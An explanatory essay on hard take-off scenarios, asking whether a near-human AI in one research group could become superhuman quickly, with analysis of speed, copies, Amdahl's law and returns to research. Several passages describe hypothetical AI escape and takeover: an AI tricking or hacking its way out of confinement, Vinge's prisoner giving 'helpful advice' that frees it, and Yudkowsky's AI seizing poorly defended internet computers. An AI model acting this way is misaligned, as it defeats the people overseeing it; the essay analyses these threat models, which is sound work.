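# Hard take-off scenarios for AI: could a near-human AI become superhuman inside one research group?

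## What is the hard take-off scenario?

A hard take-off is a hypothetical rise in artificial intelligence (AI) from near-human to far superhuman ability within hours to months. A soft take-off would cover the same distance over years or decades. A near-human AI is about as good as a skilled person at the work in question, and the most important work here is AI research. A superhuman AI, which many writers call a superintelligence, clearly beats the best people at nearly all intellectual work. People worry that a hard take-off would weaken human control, because governments, rival companies and even the AI's own makers would have very little time to notice the change and respond.

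In the classic version, a research group in one laboratory has built an AI that is slightly less able than the group's members but works much faster. They don't fully trust it, so they keep it on isolated machines and let it talk to a few people through a narrow channel. They put it to work on AI software, since that is their own line of research, and at some point it becomes slightly more capable, perhaps through a better way of searching for solutions or more hardware. The improved AI is a slightly better AI researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner, and that one leads to another. Days or weeks later, the AI is far cleverer than anyone in the group, but they are still guarding it with locks and rules they designed for the earlier version. It tricks or hacks its way out, and nobody else has anything that could match it.

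That story has six links, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Speed: the AI has to work faster than its makers, and the extra speed has to yield extra results. A fast thinker that spends most of its day waiting for experiments gains little.
2. A small gain that matters: a modest improvement near the human level has to make a large difference to what the AI can do.
3. Compounding: each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, the process fizzles.
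4. One group's lead: the group has to pull away from competitors who read the same papers and buy the same chips.
5. Oversight left behind: people have to lose the ability to see what the AI is doing, judge it and stop it in time.
6. Escape: the AI has to try to get out, succeed, and be better off outside than in.

The outcome can still be unsafe if a link fails. If only the fourth fails, several groups have a runaway AI at once. If only the sixth fails, one company owns a superhuman AI that stays where it is, and everybody else has to contend with that company. The take-off depends on the first three links, while the last three mostly determine who, if anybody, stays in charge afterwards.

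### Where the story comes from

The worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the remark in a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

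Good's argument is three sentences long and includes no timescale, laboratory or escape. It starts with a machine that already surpasses every human, a much higher starting point than in the classic story. An AI slightly below human level is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so some other process has to raise it to that level before the argument applies. The paper's abstract opens by tying human survival to the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so Good was not writing mainly as an alarmist. He argued that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also forecast, wrongly, that such a machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000.

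The comparison of a confined AI to a prisoner under guard dates from the 1990s. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine, physically or with rules, and safely use its results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that physical confinement was hopeless. Imagine, he suggested, that you are locked in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

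The image depends on how much faster the prisoner thinks than the jailers. At a million to one, a year of the prisoner's scheming takes about 32 seconds on the jailers' clock, and a decade takes a little over five minutes. But Vinge gave the million only as an example. At ten to one, the same year of scheming takes the jailers more than five weeks, long enough to discuss the advice, sleep on it and ask someone else about it. Vinge also assumes that the jailers will act on the prisoner's advice.

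Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but very fast, "weak superhumanity", and expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He thought a mind qualitatively better than ours was the more important prospect. The essay also describes the small accident that starts the classic hard take-off story. The decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who were "just tweaking some parameters" after their earlier models had all done nothing of interest.

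The version that most people now have in mind dates from late 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", nicknamed "FOOM", at some point in the development of AI. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that one AI would end up far ahead of everything else, and this was the part Hanson mainly disputed.

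Yudkowsky's post of the following day, *Hard Takeoff*, suggests several possible triggers. A few last changes to the design might turn a mediocre mind into an excellent one. The AI might become able to do AI theory as human researchers do, and from then on improve everything that goes into making it. Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM at that point, though a series of earlier improvements might get the AI there. Or the AI might suddenly gain a great deal of computing power. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then works out how to take over poorly defended computers on the internet, which gives it far more hardware, and every later improvement to its software takes effect across all of it. In this case the escape, the sixth link, comes first and causes the take-off.

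Yudkowsky deliberately made only qualitative predictions because he thought real life would bring too many jumps and bottlenecks for any equation to describe. He was quite definite about the setting, though. In a live debate in 2011, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also reprint, he described it with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a programming team much like the small AI projects of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with what others have published, and builds an AI in a basement that is smart enough to reprogram itself.

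### How fast is fast?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long a machine takes to go from human level to radical superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The categories reflect what people could do in the time available. They could adapt during a slow take-off, but in a fast one only preparations already in place would help, and "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off was likely but did not exclude a slow one.

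A hard take-off of hours to months therefore spans two of Bostrom's categories, and one of six weeks falls between them. The glossary of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, draws the line differently and defines a hard take-off as one that takes minutes, days or months. Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's claim as an AI that grows from unimportant to world-beating in about a week, and reckoned that this would take some sixty doublings of capability, or roughly one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right, because there would first be "some number of years" of pushing the AI up to a critical point, and the explosion would start from there. In the same week he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would still be enough for his argument.

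Hanson replied to the two-year version that if outsiders could see the AI after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky pointed out that they were still discussing a local event, and that keeping a secret for two years is hard but not unheard of. Locality is thus separate from speed. In a local take-off, a single group pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, which could happen quickly or fairly slowly. A take-off could also be very quick without being local, if many groups advanced together.

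Later estimates often cover a different part of AI's development. A study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, simulates the time between AI being able to perform 20% of tasks and being able to perform all of them. The median is three years. Bostrom's period of minutes or days starts at about the point where this one ends, so the two figures do not conflict.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents as Hanson's successor on the gradual side, measures take-off speed by economic growth. In his slow take-off, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even the "slow" outcome would be by far the fastest growth in history. Two people can agree on nearly every date and still disagree about whether to call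 the take-off fast, so it helps to ask at what level of ability the timing starts and at what level it ends.

### What such an AI would be made of today

In 2008, Yudkowsky pictured an AI that rewrites its own source code. Today's leading systems are built differently, which affects several of the links in the scenario.

A present-day AI model is a neural network, an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Software finds the weights automatically during a training run. It feeds the network vast amounts of text, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this on many thousands of specialised chips, typically for weeks or months. Further training then rewards the network for good answers, working code and correct solutions.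 The finished model is essentially a large file of weights.

Anyone who has an AI's weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies at once, each with all the original's skills from the start. No employer can copy a brilliant engineer this way. Compute, meaning the hardware and running time that AI work uses, limits the number of copies, and new training runs need the same chips.

A model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or opening a document. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. This repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. Agents can also assign tasks to other agents, so copies of a model can divide a project among themselves.

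The hard take-off scenario centres on AI research. Researchers think of a better training method, write the code for it and run small experiments to see whether it helps. The methods that work go into the next large training run. AI already does some of this work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on the subject, cites AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the arithmetic that networks mostly run on), helped to write the code of new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI doing research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. The essay uses the term even where people still do almost all of the work.

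The "self" in AI self-improvement could mean the AI's code or what it has learned. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected in 2008 that a real AI's code would probably be short and already well tuned, and that its mind would be a mass of learned coefficients too tangled for it to redesign. That description fits later AI very well, as does I. J. Good's 1965 guess of "vast artificial neural circuitry". Another commenter answered that the distinction makes no difference, because an AI that can write a better AI can do so whether or not anyone calls the result its self. That seems right, but today the better AI usually comes out of a new training run, which takes chips and time that editing a program in memory does not.

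In the early stories, a hard take-off happens in a small team with one program. The groups where one could happen today are large companies that run thousands of copies of a model in data centres.

*Foom & Doom 1* defends much of the old scenario, in which a small team with very little compute takes an AI to superintelligence in days, weeks or maybe months, but it has in mind a future kind of AI rather than today's models. It suggests that once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence. It contrasts this with the millions of person-years implied by *AI 2027*, a much-read forecast built around the big companies. A thousand copies of an AI, each working at ten times human speed, would get through thirty person-years of research in about a day and one million in a century. Real research does not divide up so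 neatly, and the copies would improve and multiply along the way, which would shorten the century by an unknown amount.

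## Does thinking faster make a near-human AI superhuman?

If a research group leaves 1,000 copies of a near-human AI running for eight hours overnight, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, the copies do 80,000 hours of work, or about 40 working years. But each copy gets only 80 hours, or two working weeks, so the copies can't finish a problem that needs a longer single line of thought. One copy running 10,000 times as fast as a person would also do 80,000 hours of work overnight, and it could spend them all on one line of thought. Neither arrangement helps if the problem needs an idea that this AI would never have.

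Speed, number and quality are therefore separate advantages, and Bostrom described a kind of superintelligence for each. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thought that any of these could eventually produce the others. In the classic story, an AI that starts with speed and perhaps number has to gain quality.

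### How fast, and how many?

AI models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how much text the world's chips can produce, assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. By that measure, an AI producing 35 tokens a second thinks about four times as fast as a person.

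The measure overstates the AI's advantage, though, because a model may need many more words than a person to do the same job. On software tasks that took people an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At 35 tokens a second, that takes between 48 minutes and nearly eight hours.

A laboratory could run its own copies faster than it serves customers, but it could then run fewer of them on the same chips. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve hundreds of users at once. Serving fewer users at a time can speed up each one's text, but it wastes capacity. Each step also has a fixed delay, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 milliseconds for a large model on recent Nvidia hardware. That delay alone would keep a single stream of text below 200 tokens a second, or perhaps 600 if a small helper model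 drafts several tokens ahead. Ten times human speed looks feasible on the word-count measure, but Vinge's million to one does not, even though computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons.

The possible number of copies is far more impressive. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in a working day gives 80 million "digital workers", while dividing it by the number GPT-5 used on software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It covered only tasks that AI could already do. An older method, which divides the chips' computing power by a guess at the brain's, gives about 100,000.

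In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues applied the same approach to AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They divide 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, which gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They conclude that once AI reaches expert level, a single developer's present chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that all the leading laboratories together had about 10,000 employees.

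The two estimates agree partly because they share a method. The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from models that were not yet expert researchers, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's. The company would also have to divert the chips from serving paying customers.

The figure of twenty million also combines speed with number. At 35 tokens a second, 10 trillion tokens a day is enough to run about 3.3 million copies around the clock. Each copy does six researcher-days of work every 24 hours, because it works three times as many hours as a human researcher but only twice as fast. The workforce is also growing mainly in number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year on recent trends, with a factor of 2.5 from more chips and 10 from more efficient models.

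Numbers like these would make a near-human AI superhuman almost by definition if the copies' work simply added up, but research doesn't work that way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), offers an informal standard for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Twenty thousand experts would do 200,000 years of work in that time. If work simply added up, twenty million researchers would match that in under three days, with no improvement in the AI's thinking.

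### What is another copy worth?

*Superintelligence 5* points out that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people all searching for it would find it only a bit sooner than one. A single fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, without having to split up the job or keep everyone informed. Groups have an advantage because their members know different things and approach problems differently, but copies of one model mostly lack that variety.

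Economists often describe this loss with a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to S^λ, where S is the number of researchers and λ measures how well their work adds up. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. With an illustrative λ of 0.7, a thousand copies would achieve only what 126 would if nothing were lost. Making every copy ten times faster still makes progress ten times faster if the work is all thinking, because the copies also get each other's results ten times sooner. The group that left its AI running overnight would come back to about five working years of progress instead of 40.

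Nobody knows the right λ for AI research. The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues use average 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. But computing power was growing rapidly over the same period and may explain some of that progress. λ could also fall as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a large AI workforce might do the easily divided tasks first and leave the others until later.

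The formula also implies that, for any λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. His example is a team of engineers trying to cut production costs at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

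Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the standard model. The research effort that counts is either the effort available or the amount that people and machines can usefully divide, coordinate and recombine at one time, whichever is smaller. Whatever raises the ceiling Trammell calls parallelisation technology. An accurate simulator of the factory would be an example, since engineers could test many changes at once, and so would software that lets AI agents work as a team. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

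- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it falls behind research effort but still improves faster than the technology under study, an explosion still happens, only more slowly.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep on rising.

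Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. The argument bears mostly on the explosion's timing, which is what separates a hard take-off from a soft one. Trammell acknowledges a gap in the argument, which is that hardly anyone has measured how fast the ceiling rises. One way to measure this would be to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and see when the extra agents stop helping.

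AI agents working in parallel can duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three AI workers tried to improve a piece of software without seeing the tasks that a coordinating agent had proposed for each of them. All three wrote code for the same feature, and none of it improved the score. Later in the same run, two workers submitted files that were identical except for the name of one label. The researchers saw similar overlap in both repeat runs. Better organisation does help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles wrote code for AI chips that took between 1.9% and 27.5% less time to run than code from agents that explored independently, depending on the task and the model. That gain is real, but too small to suggest that a million copies would achieve as much as a million researchers.

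Agents can also mishandle their own parallel work. *ResearchGym* (2026) let AI agents launch several experiments at once, which should have given them more results in the same time. One agent started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, concluded that the jobs had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes, ending with a score of zero. Agents running parallel experiments generally spent their time sorting out mistakes like this and did worse than agents that ran one experiment after another. The models dated from early 2026 or before, and such mistakes seem likely to go away.

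Steps that must happen in sequence are harder to speed up. Each calculation in a training run depends on the result of the one before, and big runs can take three months or more. Extra copies of the AI can start more runs but can't finish any of them sooner. Faster thinking doesn't help much either. In the project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), about 90% of the elapsed time went to queues or training, so an agent that thought instantly would have saved at most a tenth of it.

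AI copies do have some advantages over a human workforce of the same size. A new copy can use the others' code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce one large jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He also thinks developers could eventually make the copies more varied than any human team. At present they are much less varied. Trammell remarks that even a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

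### The dog that thinks fast

Greater speed avoids most of the problems of greater numbers, but it doesn't necessarily give a mind new abilities. Vinge gave the best-known statement of this problem when he asked whether a dog's mind running enormously fast would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". Presumably it would only have the same few thoughts sooner. If some hard problem is as far beyond a near-human AI as algebra is beyond a dog, running the AI faster won't help.

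Bostrom (1997) replied in *Genius dogs*, a message to an internet mailing list. He proposed training twenty poodles to answer coloured lights with a push of the paw, then running copies of their brains on an enormous computer. The virtual dogs would run up and down a tape, carrying out the simple instructions written on it. When one got bored and made a mistake, the others would outvote it. Since any computation can be broken down into steps this simple, the dogs could run a program for general intelligence, or simulate the brain of a human genius, and so perform "amazing feats of genius".

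This is correct, but the poodles supply only obedience and speed. The intelligence is in the program, which somebody else has to write. Vinge had allowed for this, adding in brackets that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might be different. So both thought that speed becomes valuable once the mind has the right design.

A near-human AI is also much better able than a dog to improve its own position. It can write down a partial result and build on it the next day, which is how people came to understand things that ancestors with much the same brains didn't. And since its work is AI research, it might be able to help with the rewiring. The dog objection still applies to any idea that the AI would never reach, or would not recognise if it did.

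### Can speed buy quality?

The simplest way to get better answers out of a fast mind is to let it try many times and keep the attempts that work. Suppose an AI solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A thousand independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and five thousand give it more than 99%. Anyone who saw only the final answer would think the AI was very good at such problems. A dog's mind has no chance of solving the problem on any attempt, so more attempts don't help it. Attempts by copies of an AI with the same blind spots aren't independent, so their chance of at least one success is lower than these figures.

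Somebody also has to know which attempt worked. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred. A thousand attempts then produce about one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass. An AI fast enough to make a million attempts would leave someone with about 11,000 answers to sort, and still only about one in eleven would be right.

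*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that laboratories can use extra chips to give each copy of an AI more time to think instead of running more copies. A longer attempt lets the AI go back to an earlier step after a mistake, but this works only if it can tell when it has gone wrong.

The AI can also be trained on the results, which strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A problem that took a thousand attempts might then take ten, and problems that were previously out of reach might be solved within a thousand. This is much closer to Vinge's rewiring because it changes the mind itself, but the extra training takes time. According to Chan and colleagues, much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this method.

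The case for turning speed into quality is strongest in those fields. Genewein and colleagues list what large and expensive AI runs have already achieved. AI has proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has proposed a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. It has also translated Bun, a half-million-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The mathematical results are the most telling because they address questions that mathematicians had not been able to settle. People can translate programs too, and the AI mainly did it faster. The list doesn't separate the effects of more attempts and longer reasoning from those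 of better models, but a fast and reliable check was available in every case.

Many other problems have no such check. *Superintelligence* suggests that a loose collection of minds might never solve a problem that doesn't break into "independently verifiable solution steps", and gives strategy and some scientific breakthroughs as possible examples. In biology, the check may be a slow and noisy experiment. Even in programming, the available check often measures the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues cite a study from March 2026 which found that many code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not have been accepted into the real project. They also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, which had weeks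 to work on one problem, tended to stick to its early choices and to choose safer options after a failure. This is evidence from only one agent and one problem, but running the agent faster would not have changed either habit.

AI may be able to learn this kind of judgement from results. Chan and colleagues also report that, in some situations, AI already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Anyone with good records of past experiments can score such predictions automatically.

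In AI research, it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster or a small model learns more from the same data, but much harder to check whether a new line of research deserves a year of the laboratory's chips. An AI can make thousands of attempts at the measurable improvements overnight. If a group relied on speed alone, its near-human AI would probably become superhuman at those first, while improving more slowly at choosing what to work on.

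## Can a small gain in capability make a large difference?

The classic hard take-off story requires that, somewhere near human level, a small improvement in an AI makes far more difference than an equal improvement did earlier. Writers have defended this idea by comparing AI to a nuclear reactor, citing the evolution of the human brain, and working through the arithmetic of automating a job bit by bit.

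### A chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction to show how much can depend on a very small difference. Enrico Fermi's team started the reaction on 2 December 1942 at the University of Chicago, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

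Fermi's team controlled the reaction with a neutron-absorbing rod, which they pulled out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then stabilized. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold, until the team shut the pile down. The neutron multiplication factor, k, was only 1.0006, and at 0.9994 the reaction would have faded.

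The pile was also close to a second, much more dangerous threshold. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fragments of the split atoms break down. The rest, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. For the prompt neutrons alone, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

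Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also points out that a heap of bricks won't push the rod back out, whereas an AI might find its way round an obstacle. The pile proves only that some processes have thresholds like this. For AI, the counterpart of k is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate when the pile would take off, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody understands intelligence that well.

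Raising k just above 1 isn't enough by itself for a hard take-off. At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds, which the pile completed in two minutes. If each round of AI improvement were 0.06% larger than the last and took a month, the rounds would take 96 years to double in size. A hard take-off needs a k well above 1 or extremely short rounds. Yudkowsky's scenario has both, because his AI improves its own software and takes over existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.

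Yudkowsky expected self-improving AIs to fall into two groups, which he called "bottleneck or breakthrough". Most would stall without outside help, a few would set off an intelligence explosion, and the border between the two groups might be narrow. But a laboratory's AI does get outside help, because human researchers do whatever it can't. A laboratory's AIs could therefore spend years near the border, with each version contributing a bit more to the next than the previous version did.

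### From apes to people

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise very similar. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody comparing the two brains could have told which species would walk on the Moon. Primates crossed some threshold that wasn't visible from outside, and AI might do the same. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but had nothing like the same consequences.

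In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky puts more weight on how our ancestors' brains changed. If better thinking had become steeply harder to produce, each further step should have taken evolution far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" but reaches much the same conclusion from a longer analysis.

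Yudkowsky's second argument is from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking were worth little, a mutation that allowed the same thinking with less brain tissue would have led evolution to shrink the brain and save energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. This is good evidence that evolution did not reach a limit between ape and human intelligence, though Yudkowsky admits that it reveals very little about the size of the returns. It also does not show that the returns continued. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests there has been no strong recent pressure for bigger ones.

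Christiano objects that evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for being good at technology, so simple changes that would have made them far better at science could go unused for millions of years. An AI company wants its product to be useful and will make any simple change that makes it ten times better. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares the chimpanzee to a company that has designed brilliant products for years but forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales will jump when it sets one up, but few companies overlook such an easy gain.

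Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, not for nuclear engineering, yet the same brains turned out to be able to build a reactor. So at least one fairly small change in the design of a mind opens up a huge range of new subjects at once. I think this is a fair reply to the claim that such changes don't exist, but it doesn't show that AI companies will come across one suddenly.

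The change in our ancestors' brains also took a long time to make a large difference. Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's dates, which put the first humans about two million years ago and the start of farming only about ten thousand years ago. Much of our power over other animals comes from knowledge accumulated since then, and Yudkowsky lists as an open question how much of the gap is due to cleverness and how much to this one-time gain. An AI trained on human writing wouldn't need thousands of years to build up a culture, but it already has much of that gain, so the remaining jump may be smaller.

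### The last human tasks

A third argument, which doesn't depend on a hidden threshold in the design of minds, is that automating the last few percent of AI research could matter far more than automating the first few. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a scenario in which AI does about 1% of the work of building new AI, and asks what would happen as that share rose to 2%, 5%, 50% and finally 100%.

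The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI does a share f of a job, and does it s times as fast as people, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The first term in the brackets is the time people still need for their part, and the second is the time the AI needs for the rest.

| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
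|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If a project needs 100 days of human work and an AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating half of the work cuts the project to about 50 days. Automating 90% cuts it to 11 days, 99% to two days, and all of it to one day. An AI that had been stuck at 99% could therefore double the project's speed by learning one more small task, the same speedup as automating the first half of the work. If the AI is only ten times as fast as people, though, that last step increases the speed by less than 10%.

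The law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but the mix in research changes. If AI makes coding almost free, a group can write much more code and spend less time deciding which code is worth writing, which eases the human bottleneck. AI can also create new human work, such as checking its output. The law also takes the AI's speed as given, although that speed depends on how much AI labour the group's chips can supply.

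*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips yields on those tasks. The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Tadepalli separates the two because the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, which would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

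In Tadepalli's model, two ceilings limit how much research a group can do. One is the total workforce, L + X, where L is the number of human researchers and X is the AI labour, counted in equivalent researchers. The other is

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where a is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is zero, nothing can make up for a missing task, and the ceiling is the same as Amdahl's limit for an infinitely fast AI. With 90% of tasks automated, that is ten times what the people could do alone. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 370 times.

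Suppose a group has 1,000 people and enough chips for the equivalent of 9,000 AI researchers. By Tadepalli's formula, the group does 10,000 researchers' worth of work once AI can do 90% of the tasks. Automating the other 10% adds nothing, because it only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Now suppose AI becomes 100 times as efficient, so the chips supply the equivalent of 900,000 researchers. With 90% of tasks automated, the remaining human tasks limit the group to about 200,000 researchers' worth of work. Automating nearly all of them raises that to 901,000. Automating the last human tasks makes a large difference only if the group has far more AI labour than its people can keep up with. By the estimates of millions of AI researchers per company, today's largest developers would be in that position if the AIs were good enough.

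For progress to keep accelerating, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the pace. Tadepalli estimates each from recent data:

- For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how METR's tasks vary in length, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
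- For efficiency, the central estimate is that a chip's output on a fixed task grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew nearly 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency only just kept up with the effort going into it.

Progress accelerates only if returns to research effort exceed 1. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), so both are very uncertain. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

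On these numbers, a small gain in capability matters less than the classic story requires, because capability isn't what limits research. A small change in efficiency could matter more, since a fall of about 6% in its returns would prevent sustained acceleration. But just above that threshold, the acceleration is gentle, as it was in Fermi's pile. With returns of 1.07, doubling all the research done so far would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

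The data are weak. Estimates of efficiency growth in the sources that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% to more than 200% a year. The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. It always keeps some tasks for people, so it can't describe what happens after full automation. An AI with better judgement than any human about what to research would count in the model only as a gain in efficiency.

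### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will normally build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be powerful enough to transform the world. AI that was mediocre at improving itself would also come before AI that was great at it. By the time the great one arrived, the mediocre one would already have sped up research, and its rivals would have something similar.

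Amdahl's law fits this view quite well. A group has to pass through 50% and 90% automation before it reaches 99%, and at 90% it would already be working nine times as fast. If time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, Tadepalli's figures imply that the human share of the work would take about eleven months to fall from 10% to 1%. That is fast, but people would have time to notice. AI's own contribution to research could shorten those eleven months.

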